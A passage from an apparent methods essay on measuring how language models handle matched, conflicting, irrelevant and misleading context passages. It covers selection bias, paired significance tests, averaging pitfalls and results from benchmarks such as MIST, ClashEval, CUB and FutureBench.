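GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. For example, it calculated 22 / 2 + 9 correctly without the pseudo-words but got 19 with them. The pseudo-words also helped on some questions. Asked which of several listed vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the pseudo-words and correctly chose E with them.

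To check the correction, Zhang and colleagues used half the answers to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss, repeating this over 200 random splits. The estimated loss for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points (95% interval 19.9 to 38.1), so the large loss is not an artefact of picking the unluckiest questions.

The same precaution weakened another result. The researchers tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts how much irrelevant text will change its accuracy. The correlation was 0.66 when they computed both measures from the same answers, but 0.21 when they used separate answers for each. The two do seem to be related, but much of the higher correlation came from chance variation that both measures shared.

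The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, whereas two halves of one model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. The changes are therefore real for each model, but removing a single set of fragile questions from a dataset would not work for every model.

Most of these tests ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is in ordinary use. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The effect also appeared with only ten tokens of pseudo-words and with ordinary web pages, so it doesn't depend on very long or meaningless text.

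### Gains that the restriction leaves out

A retention rate starts at 100% and can only fall. If an experimenter had kept only the GPQA questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got right at first, the results would have shown a loss, even though the added text raised its overall accuracy by 8.5 points. The gains were on questions it had often got wrong, and the restriction removes most of those.

Song and colleagues publish enough counts to show how this works. When they reversed the order of the options, the answers of Jev 1.14 changed as follows:

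| | Right in reversed order | Wrong in reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in original order** | 747 | 113 |
| **Wrong in original order** | 120 | 720 |

When the options were reversed, the model lost 13.1% of the 860 answers it had first got right. Its accuracy on all 1,700 questions still rose slightly, from 50.6% to 51.0%, because it got 120 questions right that it had first got wrong. The 13.1% measures how often a correct answer became wrong, but it is not evidence that reversing the options makes the model less accurate overall.

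Researchers can repair this by also running the excluded questions and reporting how many the model now gets right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) does this for two models whose users challenged their answers. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers, and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. These loss and recovery rates are not directly comparable, because a model can leave a correct answer for any of several wrong ones but has to find the single right one to recover. The rates also have different denominators, so papers should publish the counts as well.

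### Models judged on different questions

If each model is tested only on the questions it answered correctly, a stronger model is tested on more questions. The additional questions are ones the weaker model got wrong, so they are probably harder, and a model may change its answers to them more easily. The stronger model can then have a higher flip rate simply because its questions are harder.

The MIST benchmark, which Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, has two results that raise this concern. Each model answers 1,000 questions with no added text and again with a misleading hint. The flip rate is the share of its correct answers that become wrong:

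| Model | Right without the hint | Flip rate | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 847 (84.7%) | 20.1% | 170 |
| Qwen3-4B | 945 (94.5%) | 35.0% | 331 |

Qwen3-4B is more accurate without the hint and seems much easier to mislead. But its rate is based on 98 more questions than the other model's, and the two sets of questions may differ by more than that. The published totals don't show which questions both models got right without the hint, but there must be at least 847 + 945 − 1,000 = 792 of them (79.2% of the 1,000).

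Qwen3-4B has the higher flip rate on the shared questions, whatever the size of the overlap. Suppose the overlap is only 792 questions and the flips are distributed to make Qwen3-4B's rate as low as possible relative to Qwen2.5-7B's. All 170 of Qwen2.5-7B's flips are then on shared questions, which gives a rate of 170/792, or about 21.5%. Qwen3-4B flips on all 153 of its questions outside the overlap, which leaves 178 flips on shared questions and a rate of 178/792, or about 22.5%. A larger overlap would widen this gap.

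These bounds do not account for sampling error. In the extreme case the two rates are about one point apart, which is less than the standard error of each published flip rate (about 1.5 points). The benchmark also uses one run per condition, so some of the flips in both rows may come from questions that were passed by luck.

The same calculation fails for models that are further apart in ability. On Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 medical questions, GPT-5.6's 912 known items and Mistral 7B's 541 may share as few as 453. In that case, GPT-5.6's misleading rate, which is 9.8% on its own known items, could be as high as 19.6% on the shared ones, and Mistral's, which is 26.8% on its own, could be as low as 12.6%. The totals alone don't determine which model is easier to mislead on the same questions, although the order would reverse only if the errors were distributed in an unlikely way.

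### Choosing a common set of questions

The direct solution is to compare models only on questions that all of them answered correctly in the baseline. Song and colleagues did this for eight models, which left 487 of the 1,700 questions. The share of correct first answers that survived all the changes of order was:

| Model | On its own correct answers | On the 487 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
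| GPT-6.1-sol | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 72.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.1% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.0% | 69.6% |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did eight or nine points worse than the two versions of Jev when it was judged on the questions it had answered correctly itself. The difference disappeared on the shared questions, so it apparently came from the set of questions used to judge Qwen. GPT-6.1-sol still led on the shared questions, and GLM still trailed.

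Every model's retention rate was higher on the shared questions, which suggests that these questions are easier. Results on this set compare the models on questions that even the weakest can answer, so readers can learn little from them about the harder questions for which someone might choose a strong model. The set also depends on which models are included. Adding a weak model removes questions for all the others, which changes their scores even though they gave the same answers.

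The question set shrinks further if every model must succeed repeatedly, as Luo and colleagues required, leaving them with 86 questions. If a model follows the false document on half of 86 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%, which is too wide to distinguish models with similar rates.

Another way to get a common set is to choose questions that one model can answer from memory. For the CounterFact part of their benchmark, Hagström and colleagues selected facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorized. They expected larger models to have memorized most of these facts too, and found that every model in the benchmark had memorized at least 70%. The set stays the same when someone adds a model. Lucky guesses by the other models also can't affect it, because their answers aren't used to choose the questions.

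The model under test may not know every fact that Pythia knows, and a model may follow a conflicting passage more readily when it does not know the answer. A model that knows only 70% of the facts can therefore seem to rely on passages more than one that knows them all. The results show only how models behave on facts that Pythia knows, many of which are probably well known. The experimenter can tell whether a passage has overridden a model's own memory only by also checking what that model knows.

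An experimenter can instead keep a separate set of questions for each model, and report how many were kept and the results on those excluded. This suits someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know how often passages will overturn its correct answers. It is less suitable for ranking models, since their sets still differ. Because the choice of set depends on the purpose, it is most useful to publish the result for every question, so that readers can construct any of these sets themselves.

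### Paired tests and intervals

Even when two runs use the same questions, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance. The scores tend to rise and fall together, depending on how hard the questions are. A test that treats the runs as independent ignores this and usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for language models, uses only the questions on which the two runs disagree. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. With *N* questions, accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*)/*N*, so the questions with the same result in both runs don't affect the difference. If the change of passage has no overall effect on accuracy, a question that changes is equally likely to go either way, as in a coin toss. The test asks how often *b* + *c* fair tosses would give a split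 at least as uneven as the one observed. With many questions, a good approximation is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if there is no effect.

For Jev 1.14 with reversed options, *b* is 113 and *c* is 120, so the result is 49/233, or about 0.21. This shows no sign of an overall change in accuracy, even though 233 questions changed between right and wrong. McNemar's test compares losses with gains, so it can't detect instability when the two are nearly equal. To judge whether 233 changes is unusually high, the experimenter needs to know how many answers change between right and wrong in an identical rerun.

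Pairing can make a small effect detectable. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that stores some intermediate results at lower precision to save memory. Its accuracy was 0.79 points lower than the original's, with a paired standard error of 0.19 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they had treated the two runs as independent, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points and the drop would have been hard to tell from noise.

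McNemar's test is badly misleading if the experimenter first removes the questions that the model got wrong in the baseline. No remaining question can go from wrong to right, so *c* is always zero. In the Jev example, *b* = 113 and *c* = 0 give a value of 113, which looks like overwhelming evidence of harm. Even an identical rerun would look significant if the model missed a few questions that it had first got right by luck. The test is valid on the kept questions if the experimenter runs the baseline again and compares this rerun with the changed passage, because each question can then go either way.

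A test shows only whether an effect can be distinguished from zero, so papers should also give an interval for its size. Song and colleagues used a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. They recomputed the difference between two models on each of 2,000 samples and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. On the shared questions, GPT-6.1-sol's retention rate was 13.3 points higher than Jev 1.13's, with an interval from 9.9 to 16.6. The difference between Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Jev 1.13 was −0.2 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 3.7, so either model could be better by a few points.

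The bootstrap has to resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together, as Zhang and colleagues did. Twenty answers to each of 500 questions make 10,000 answers, but treating them as 10,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow, because asking the same question again does not show how the model would do on a different one.

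## What goes wrong when only one setting is reported

A narrow interval around a score doesn't help if several kinds of behaviour would produce the same score. Imagine three models that each have 60% of the answers to a set of questions in memory. The *copier* takes its answer from whatever passage it receives. The *memory-only* model never uses the passage. The *selective* model uses the passage if it answers the question and falls back on memory if it doesn't, as Li and colleagues recommend. If all three read perfectly, they get these results:

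| Model | Correct with matched passages | Follow rate with conflicting passages | Correct with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory-only | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Selective | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The copier's score equals the selective model's with both matched and conflicting passages, so reporting these two settings doesn't distinguish them. Their scores differ with irrelevant passages, but in that setting the selective and memory-only models both score 60%. Distinguishing all three models requires irrelevant passages plus either of the other two settings.

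Conflicting passages are usually the better choice for that second setting. The memory-only model is 40 points behind with matched passages only because it can't answer 40% of the questions from memory. If it could answer 95% of them, the gap would shrink to five points, and a few scoring errors could hide it. With conflicting passages, the gap would still be 100 points.

### When the passage should lose

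The table assumes that a model should believe what it reads. Someone worried about planted falsehoods wants the true answer even when the passage contradicts it. No model can then do better than 60% with conflicting passages, because for the other 40% of questions the true answer is in neither the passage nor its memory. A *memory-first* model would reach that limit by trusting its memory where it has an answer and using the passage for everything else. Counting only true answers as correct, the results become:

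| Model | Matched | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory-only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Memory-first | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Distinguishing these four models requires all three columns. Without the irrelevant passages, the copier looks like the selective model. Without the conflicting passages, the selective model looks like the memory-first model. Without the matched passages, the memory-only model also looks like the memory-first model. This last confusion is the most likely in practice, because people who study false passages tend to report results only for those passages. The memory-only model then gets the best possible score by ignoring every passage.

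Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, give this as the reason for their own design. They point out that a model can trivially excel at rejecting wrong passages by always ignoring the passage, so they also test cases where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and changed the answers in the accompanying documents by varying amounts. A drug dose, for example, became anything from a tenth of the true figure to ten times as much. They then looked at the cases in which only one of the two sources was right:

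| Model | Kept its own answer when only that was right | Took the passage's answer when only that was right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 90.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 84.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 79.3% | 50.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, so a test of corrections alone would have rated them the same, but Claude Opus was much better at rejecting false passages. A model that always copies the passage would score 0% on rejecting false passages and 100% on accepting corrections, for an average of 50%. A model that never copies would get the reverse scores and the same average. Llama 3 did no better on average than either.

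These models date from 2024, and the test has no passages that don't answer the question. In the paper's table, Claude Opus takes a false answer from the passage 31.3% of the time, but the text gives this "context bias" as 15.7%. The second figure is half the first, apparently because the researchers divided by the cases in both columns of the table.

### What each setting rewards

When only results with matched passages are reported, a model that answers from memory can appear to be using the passage. Li and colleagues trained two versions of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to answer questions with passages. For one version they used ordinary training, in which the target was always the true answer, even when the passage didn't contain it. For the other, they added conflicting passages and set every target by the researchers' order of priority. The two versions did about equally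 well on ordinary TriviaQA passages, but with conflicting passages the follow rate was 24 times higher after the new training. The researchers measured the follow rate on questions that all five of their models could answer from memory before either kind of training. On such questions, a correct answer with a matched passage is the weakest evidence that a model used the passage.

If following a conflicting passage counts as success, the test rewards models that pick up anything in the text. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* offers some evidence of this from small models trained on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the researchers added a string of words to each matched passage to draw the model away from the right answer, three of six models still got 55% to 71% of known items right, but the other three got only 4% to 37%. With conflicting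 passages, the three easily distracted models gave the substitute answer 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for the other three. The researchers suggest that the distractible models attend to everything in the passage, which helps when the passage contradicts memory. The pattern doesn't hold on a set of medical questions, where the most easily distracted model, ALBERT, also followed conflicting passages least often.

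When a paper reports only irrelevant passages, a model can score well by ignoring whatever it is given. Hagström and colleagues tested a decoding method called ACD, which blends the model's predictions with and without the passage according to how uncertain each is. They used CounterFact, their set of one-sentence facts. With irrelevant passages, ACD raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights kept from 77.2% to 92.6%. With conflicting passages, the rate at which it followed the passage fell from 77.6% to 2.3%. The score with matched passages fell only from 99.9% to 97.6%, because the model already knew most of these facts. Without the results for conflicting passages, ACD would have looked like a clear improvement.

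### One question with four kinds of hint

The MIST benchmark, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, tests these tendencies on a single set of questions. Of its 1,000 questions, 800 come from existing sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Annotators wrote the other 200, which are longer and may require the reader to combine several notes, for instance about a workplace policy. Each question has four versions:

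- The *clean* version has no added text.
- The *misleading* version adds a hint that points to a plausible wrong answer.
- The *correct-context* version adds a hint that points to the right answer, in the same style and with about the same confidence.
- The *irrelevant* version adds text of similar length from the same kind of source, which mentions neither answer.

The hints imitate answer keys, retrieved documents, lecture notes, forum replies, the user's own opinion and several other sources. A second annotator checked each version for ambiguity and for clues to the answer. Software then scored the final answers by exact match, so a judge model's memory could not affect the grades.

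Most of these questions require the model to work out the answer, and many hints state an answer without evidence. A wrong hint therefore differs from a document that updates a fact, and Sun and colleagues always count following the hint as an error. MIST is better evidence of how models treat suggested answers than of how they use retrieved documents.

All 23 models in the main comparison did worse with misleading hints, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Some of the results were:

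| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 36.2% | 76.8% | 53.9% |

The first four models are within about three points of each other in every column except the misleading one, where they span 29 points. Reporting only one of the other columns would make them look interchangeable.

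The drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of how often misleading hints change a model's correct answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest model in the comparison, had the smallest drop, 7.2 points, even though the hints overturned half of its correct answers. The drop was small because the model had answered only 395 questions correctly without a hint, and because with the hints it got about 126 others right, probably by guessing.

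### Training on one kind of passage

Sun and colleagues used MIST to test what happens when developers train a model only to resist misleading hints. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They collected training questions, separate from the benchmark, that a model answered correctly until a misleading hint changed its answer. In each pair, the correct answer was preferred and the answer that followed the hint was rejected.

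For Llama-3.2-3B, they compared this with a method of their own, SCOPE, which uses the same pairs of answers but spreads the prompts equally over the four versions:

| Training | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| All four versions (SCOPE) | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% |

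Training on misleading hints alone gave the best score of any method on misleading hints, and accuracy also rose slightly on the clean and irrelevant versions. But accuracy with correct hints fell by 22.1 points, a drop that a paper reporting only the other three settings would have missed.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a model learning to distrust added text in general, but the problem seems worse than that. A model that ignored every hint would score about 71% with a correct hint, as it would with none. The trained model scored 56.4%, so it seems to have learned to avoid the suggested answer on some questions, even when it would have chosen that answer unprompted.

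The same training did far less damage to Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 80.5% with misleading hints and fell from 98.1% to 95.4% with correct hints. Each result comes from one training run, so the collapse in Llama may not be typical. The collapse still shows that the damage can be large and that a test with only misleading hints can miss all of it.

Even a small loss of accuracy can change which method looks best. When Sun and colleagues left the correct-context prompts out of SCOPE's training for Qwen3-4B, misleading hints overturned 15.7% of the model's correct answers, compared with 16.3% for the full method. Someone ranking the two by that rate would pick the reduced version, although it was less accurate in all four settings. Its rate was lower partly because it had fewer correct answers to begin with. The 0.6-point difference is also well within the margin of error.

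In 2022, Li and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in one of the first studies to test conflicting and irrelevant passages together. They trained some models only on passages that contained the answer. These models followed conflicting passages more often than ordinarily trained models did, but they were the worst at ignoring irrelevant passages because they had learned to extract an answer from every passage.

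Including irrelevant passages in training was not enough to prevent this. The ordinary training had as many of them as the researchers' version, but it always used the true answer as the target, whether or not the model knew it. Models trained this way were much worse at ignoring irrelevant passages than models without such training. With the researchers' targets, PaLM 540B did six times as well at this as after the ordinary training, and 1.6 times as well as before either.

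When the researchers removed the conflicting passages from their training data, the follow rate fell most, and when they removed the irrelevant ones, resistance to irrelevant text fell most, so neither score could replace the other. Their measure of resistance is lenient, however. It counts a response as a success if fewer than half of its words appear in the passage, so it doesn't distinguish an answer the model remembered from one it invented.

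### Seven methods in three settings

Developers can also change how a model uses passages without this kind of training. Hagström and colleagues built their benchmark, CUB, to compare such methods, because researchers had usually tested each one only in the setting it was meant to improve. They ran seven methods on 11 models, leaving out combinations that were incompatible:

- *Fine-tuning* follows Li and colleagues' recipe.
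- *Prompting* picks the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset.
- *Multi-agent* has the model judge separately whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer is faithful to it, and then correct itself.
- *PH3 +context* and *PH3 +memory* switch off parts of the network that seem to carry information from memory or from the passage, respectively.
- *COIECD* and *ACD* combine the predictions made with and without the passage. COIECD aims to make the model follow conflicting passages, and ACD to make it resist irrelevant ones.

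The table gives their binary context utilisation scores, which for irrelevant passages reward a model for keeping its earlier answer.

| Model and dataset | Method | Matched | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | None | 96.6% | 36.0% | 79.0% | 70.5% |
| | PH3 +context | 97.8% | 96.3% | 16.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct, Natural Questions | None | 81.4% | 59.9% | 43.8% | 61.7% |
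| | COIECD | 79.7% | 61.6% | 36.8% | 59.4% |
| | ACD | 80.1% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Natural Questions | None | 84.2% | 54.2% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| | Multi-agent | 82.0% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.0% |

Each method in the table gains in one setting and loses in another. PH3 +context is the most extreme case. It raised the follow rate by 60 points but lowered stability with irrelevant passages by 62, so its average barely changed. Across all the models, each method's average gain was close to zero on both Natural Questions and the fact-checking set DRUID. Hagström and colleagues conclude that no existing method handles both relevant and irrelevant passages well.

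The gains with conflicting passages also depended on the dataset. With better prompts, GPT-4.1's follow rate rose from 25.7% to 95.6% on CounterFact but fell from 54.2% to 49.2% on Natural Questions. This is partly because the default prompt for CounterFact contained no instructions, while the one for Natural Questions did. A method can therefore seem powerful on CounterFact just by making up for a poor prompt. Hagström and colleagues list fine-tuning among the methods that brought models close to 100% on CounterFact, but in their table it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 53.1% to 90.3% and the 32-billion-weight Instruct model only from 4.9% to 18.0%.

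In tests of the multi-agent method, a fault that was hidden with matched and irrelevant passages appeared with conflicting ones. Hagström and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B whether CounterFact passages were relevant. It was right for 99.2% of the matched passages and 99.9% of the irrelevant ones, but only 10.7% of the conflicting ones. In their explanations, the models often stated the fact as they remembered it and concluded that the passage must be irrelevant. The model was apparently checking whether the passage agreed with its memory, which gives the same verdicts as a real test of relevance when passages are matched or irrelevant.

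### A recent method and its missing setting

Papers on new methods have begun to report more than one setting, though often not all three. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, study contrastive decoding, which makes a model follow passages more closely by favouring words that the passage made more likely. In the common version, called context-aware decoding, the score of each possible next token *y* is

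(1 + γ) · log *P*(*y* | *q*, *p*) − γ · log *P*(*y* | *q*),

where *q* is the question, *p* the passage and γ the strength of the effect. At γ = 0, the model answers as usual. The researchers tested several strengths on conflicting passages and on ordinary ones, which support the reference answer. Averaged over six models, the scores changed by these numbers of points:

| Strength γ | Conflicting passages | Ordinary passages |
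|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

A researcher who tested only conflicting passages would choose a strength of 2. Compared with a strength of 1, this gains 0.2 points on those passages but loses another 5.6 on ordinary ones, which are far more common in most systems.

Lee and colleagues avoid the loss by checking the model's normal answer first. They keep the answer if it appears in the passage, and otherwise generate up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. This raised the score by 12.5 points on conflicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, better than all eight methods they compared it with.

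They did not report a test in which the passage lacks the answer. Their closest experiment added passages from four other questions but kept the right passage among them. The procedure's steps suggest that an irrelevant passage could cause it to replace a correct answer. Suppose the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, the passage is about plant cells, and the model correctly answers "Germany". Because "Germany" isn't in the passage, the procedure makes up to two attempts to find a replacement. It also asks the model the question without the passage, gets "Germany" again, and rules out any replacement that repeats it. The procedure keeps the original answer only if neither attempt produces a different one.

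This is less of a problem if the passage is certain to contain the answer. Lee and colleagues want models to base their answers on the passage, which is sensible when the user has supplied the right document. But if a retriever sometimes returns irrelevant passages, the procedure could replace correct answers with text from an irrelevant passage, and neither reported setting would reveal it.

### What an average assumes

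Reporting all three settings doesn't help much if readers look only at the average. On facts that a model knows, the copier scores 100%, 100% and 0% with matched, conflicting and irrelevant passages, and the memory-only model scores 100%, 0% and 100%. Both average 66.7%. Two commercial models came close to these extremes on CounterFact with the default prompt:

| Model | Matched | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Average |
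|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4% | 2.6% | 92.4% | 64.8% |

The averages differ by 3.2 points, although the two models behaved in opposite ways whenever the passage was not matched.

An average also assumes a particular mix of passages. If a system's passages are matched, conflicting and irrelevant in the proportions *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the score to expect in use is

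*w*₁ · (matched score) + *w*₂ · (conflicting score) + *w*₃ · (irrelevant score).

The plain average weights the three kinds of passage equally, which would fit only a very poor retriever. Suppose that 80% of passages are matched, 5% conflicting and 15% irrelevant. Command A would then score about 86% and GPT-4.1 mini about 94%. With 15% conflicting and 5% irrelevant, Command A would score about 95% and GPT-4.1 mini about 85%. The choice between the two models depends almost entirely on whether conflicting or irrelevant passages are more common, which can't be determined from the published average.

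After the one-sided training, Llama-3.2-3B gained 8.9 points with misleading hints and lost 22.1 with correct ones. By the same arithmetic, among questions that come with a hint towards some answer, the training helps overall only if more than about 71% of the hints are wrong.

The weight given to each kind of passage can also differ between datasets in the same table. CUB's average for Natural Questions gives each kind about a third of the weight. Its average for DRUID weights each kind by its number of test samples, and only about 17 samples have irrelevant passages. A method could go from perfect to useless on those samples and change the DRUID average by less than half a point.

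The test has only 17 irrelevant samples, so the score for irrelevant passages moves in steps of almost six points. A score of 94.12% (16 out of 17) has a 95% interval from about 71% to nearly 100%. Hagström and colleagues put 66 other irrelevant samples in the set they used for tuning the methods.

The small number matters when they list the best compromises between using relevant passages and resisting irrelevant ones. A combination of model and method makes the list if no other combination is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Such a list avoids having to weight the two goals. For DRUID it contains two entries:

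| Model and method | Matched and conflicting, averaged | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct, multi-agent | 74.34% | 94.12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, COIECD | 46.33% | 100.0% |

The smaller model is on the list because it gets one more sample right out of 17, although it is 28 points behind on the other measure, which uses more than 4,000 samples. The list also still averages scores on matched and conflicting passages, so the smaller model's 46.33% combines 87.8% on matched passages with 4.8% on conflicting ones.

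The score for a single setting can be an average over very different cases. In MIST, misleading hints presented as retrieved documents overturned 25.5% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, and hints presented as the user's opinion overturned none. In *ClashEval*, models accepted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, so a test with larger errors would make the same model look more resistant. Papers therefore need to describe the mix of cases within each setting as well as the number of items.

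An experimenter who wants a single number that is harder to misread can report the percentage of questions on which a model responds as it should with all three passages. On known items, the copier and the memory-only model both score 0%, because each fails one setting every time, and the selective model scores 100%. The measure is strict, since one scoring error is enough to fail a question. It also doesn't show which setting caused a failure, so the experimenter still has to report the three separate scores with it.

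## How instructions and the task change which source should win

To score a model's answers, an experimenter has to decide what the model should do when the passage is false. Researchers use two standards: *faithfulness*, which requires the answer the passage supports, and *factual correctness*, which requires the true answer. If a passage falsely says that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the answer "Taiwan" is faithful but incorrect, and "Germany" is correct but unfaithful. If a model follows false passages 90% of the time, one paper can report that as 90% success and another as 90% failure.

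Faithfulness to a passage suits people who want to know what a text says. A lawyer who asks for the deadline in a contract needs the date in the contract, even if it looks like a mistake. Grading also requires faithfulness. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o had to decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer. The reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The response agreed, but it repeated a passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That would be sensible in a medical adviser, but here it was an error because the task was only to check for agreement.

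Judging answers by correctness suits people who want a fact and have not chosen the source. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that, in May 2024, recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article.

### Telling a model to check the passage

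A prompt can tell the model which standard to apply, and the person who writes it may not notice. A request to check the passage seems like a safeguard, but it often comes with an instruction to base the answer on that passage. Lai and Huang built FutureBench to measure what such prompts do. It has 3,629 questions about dated news events:

- 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models tested on them.
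- 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and of a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each model answers every question four times, with a true passage, a false passage, an insufficient passage and no passage. The main comparison is between two prompts. Under *Baseline*, the model may use both the passage and its own knowledge, and should give the answer it believes is correct if they conflict. Under *Verify*, it should check whether the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent, and abstain if not. It should base its answer primarily on the passage, but may use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions.

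On the earlier events, Verify made every model worse with both true and false passages:

| Model | False answers, Baseline | False answers, Verify | Change on known items | Change on unknown items | Accuracy with true passages, Baseline | Accuracy with true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | +16.4 | +0.3 | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | +12.3 | −0.9 | 82.9% | 65.0% |
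| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | +14.9 | +1.5 | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | +37.3 | +13.9 | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | +60.4 | +41.1 | 85.8% | 64.2% |

The "false answers" columns give the share of questions on which the model adopted the false passage's answer, and the changes are in percentage points. One question asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The model o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage, and again under Baseline with a false passage. Under Verify, it switched to the false passage's answer, Julian Castro. Over all the earlier events, only six of its answers changed away from the false one under Verify, while 976 changed to it, including 707 that had been correct.

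The larger increases on known items suggest that Verify mainly displaced answers the models could have given from memory. The 41.1-point increase on o4-mini's unknown items came partly from the false answer replacing abstentions and unrelated errors. o4-mini may also have known some of these items, since they were classified as unknown from a single run without a passage.

Lai and Huang count only the true answer as correct under either prompt. But a fluent false passage can be relevant, sufficient and consistent, and Verify makes the passage the primary source. A model that accepts such a passage may be following the prompt, so the increase is better evidence of a problem with the prompt than with the models.

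The losses with true passages are harder to defend by either standard. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers under Verify, and 536 of them became abstentions even though the passage was supposed to contain the answer. On 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly under Baseline with either passage, it abstained under Verify when the passage was true and gave the planted answer when it was false. A useful check would lead it to answer when the passage is true and abstain when it is false. One possible reason is that the answers are stated more plainly in some of the false passages than in the true ones. The software checked only that the right words appeared in each passage, so it could not rule this out.

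### Events the models had not learned about

On the later events, Verify no longer raised the rate of false answers in every model:

| Model | False answers, Baseline | False answers, Verify | Accuracy with true passages, Baseline | Accuracy with true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
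| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The models could answer few of these questions from memory, so Verify had few correct answers to displace. Where the rate fell, the models mostly abstained instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the false answer on 247 questions, abstaining on 243 and giving the true answer on four. It also abstained on 290 questions it had answered correctly with a true passage.

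Lai and Huang used a third prompt, *Passage-first*, on 902 of the later questions to separate the effect of the check from that of the rule about which source comes first. This prompt gives the passage priority without asking for a check. It raised the rate of false answers above Baseline in all five models tested with it. The rate was lower under Verify than under Passage-first in all five, but by very different amounts. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% under Passage-first and 95.6% under Verify. For Llama 4 Maverick, they were 90.7%, 96.7% and 79.2%.

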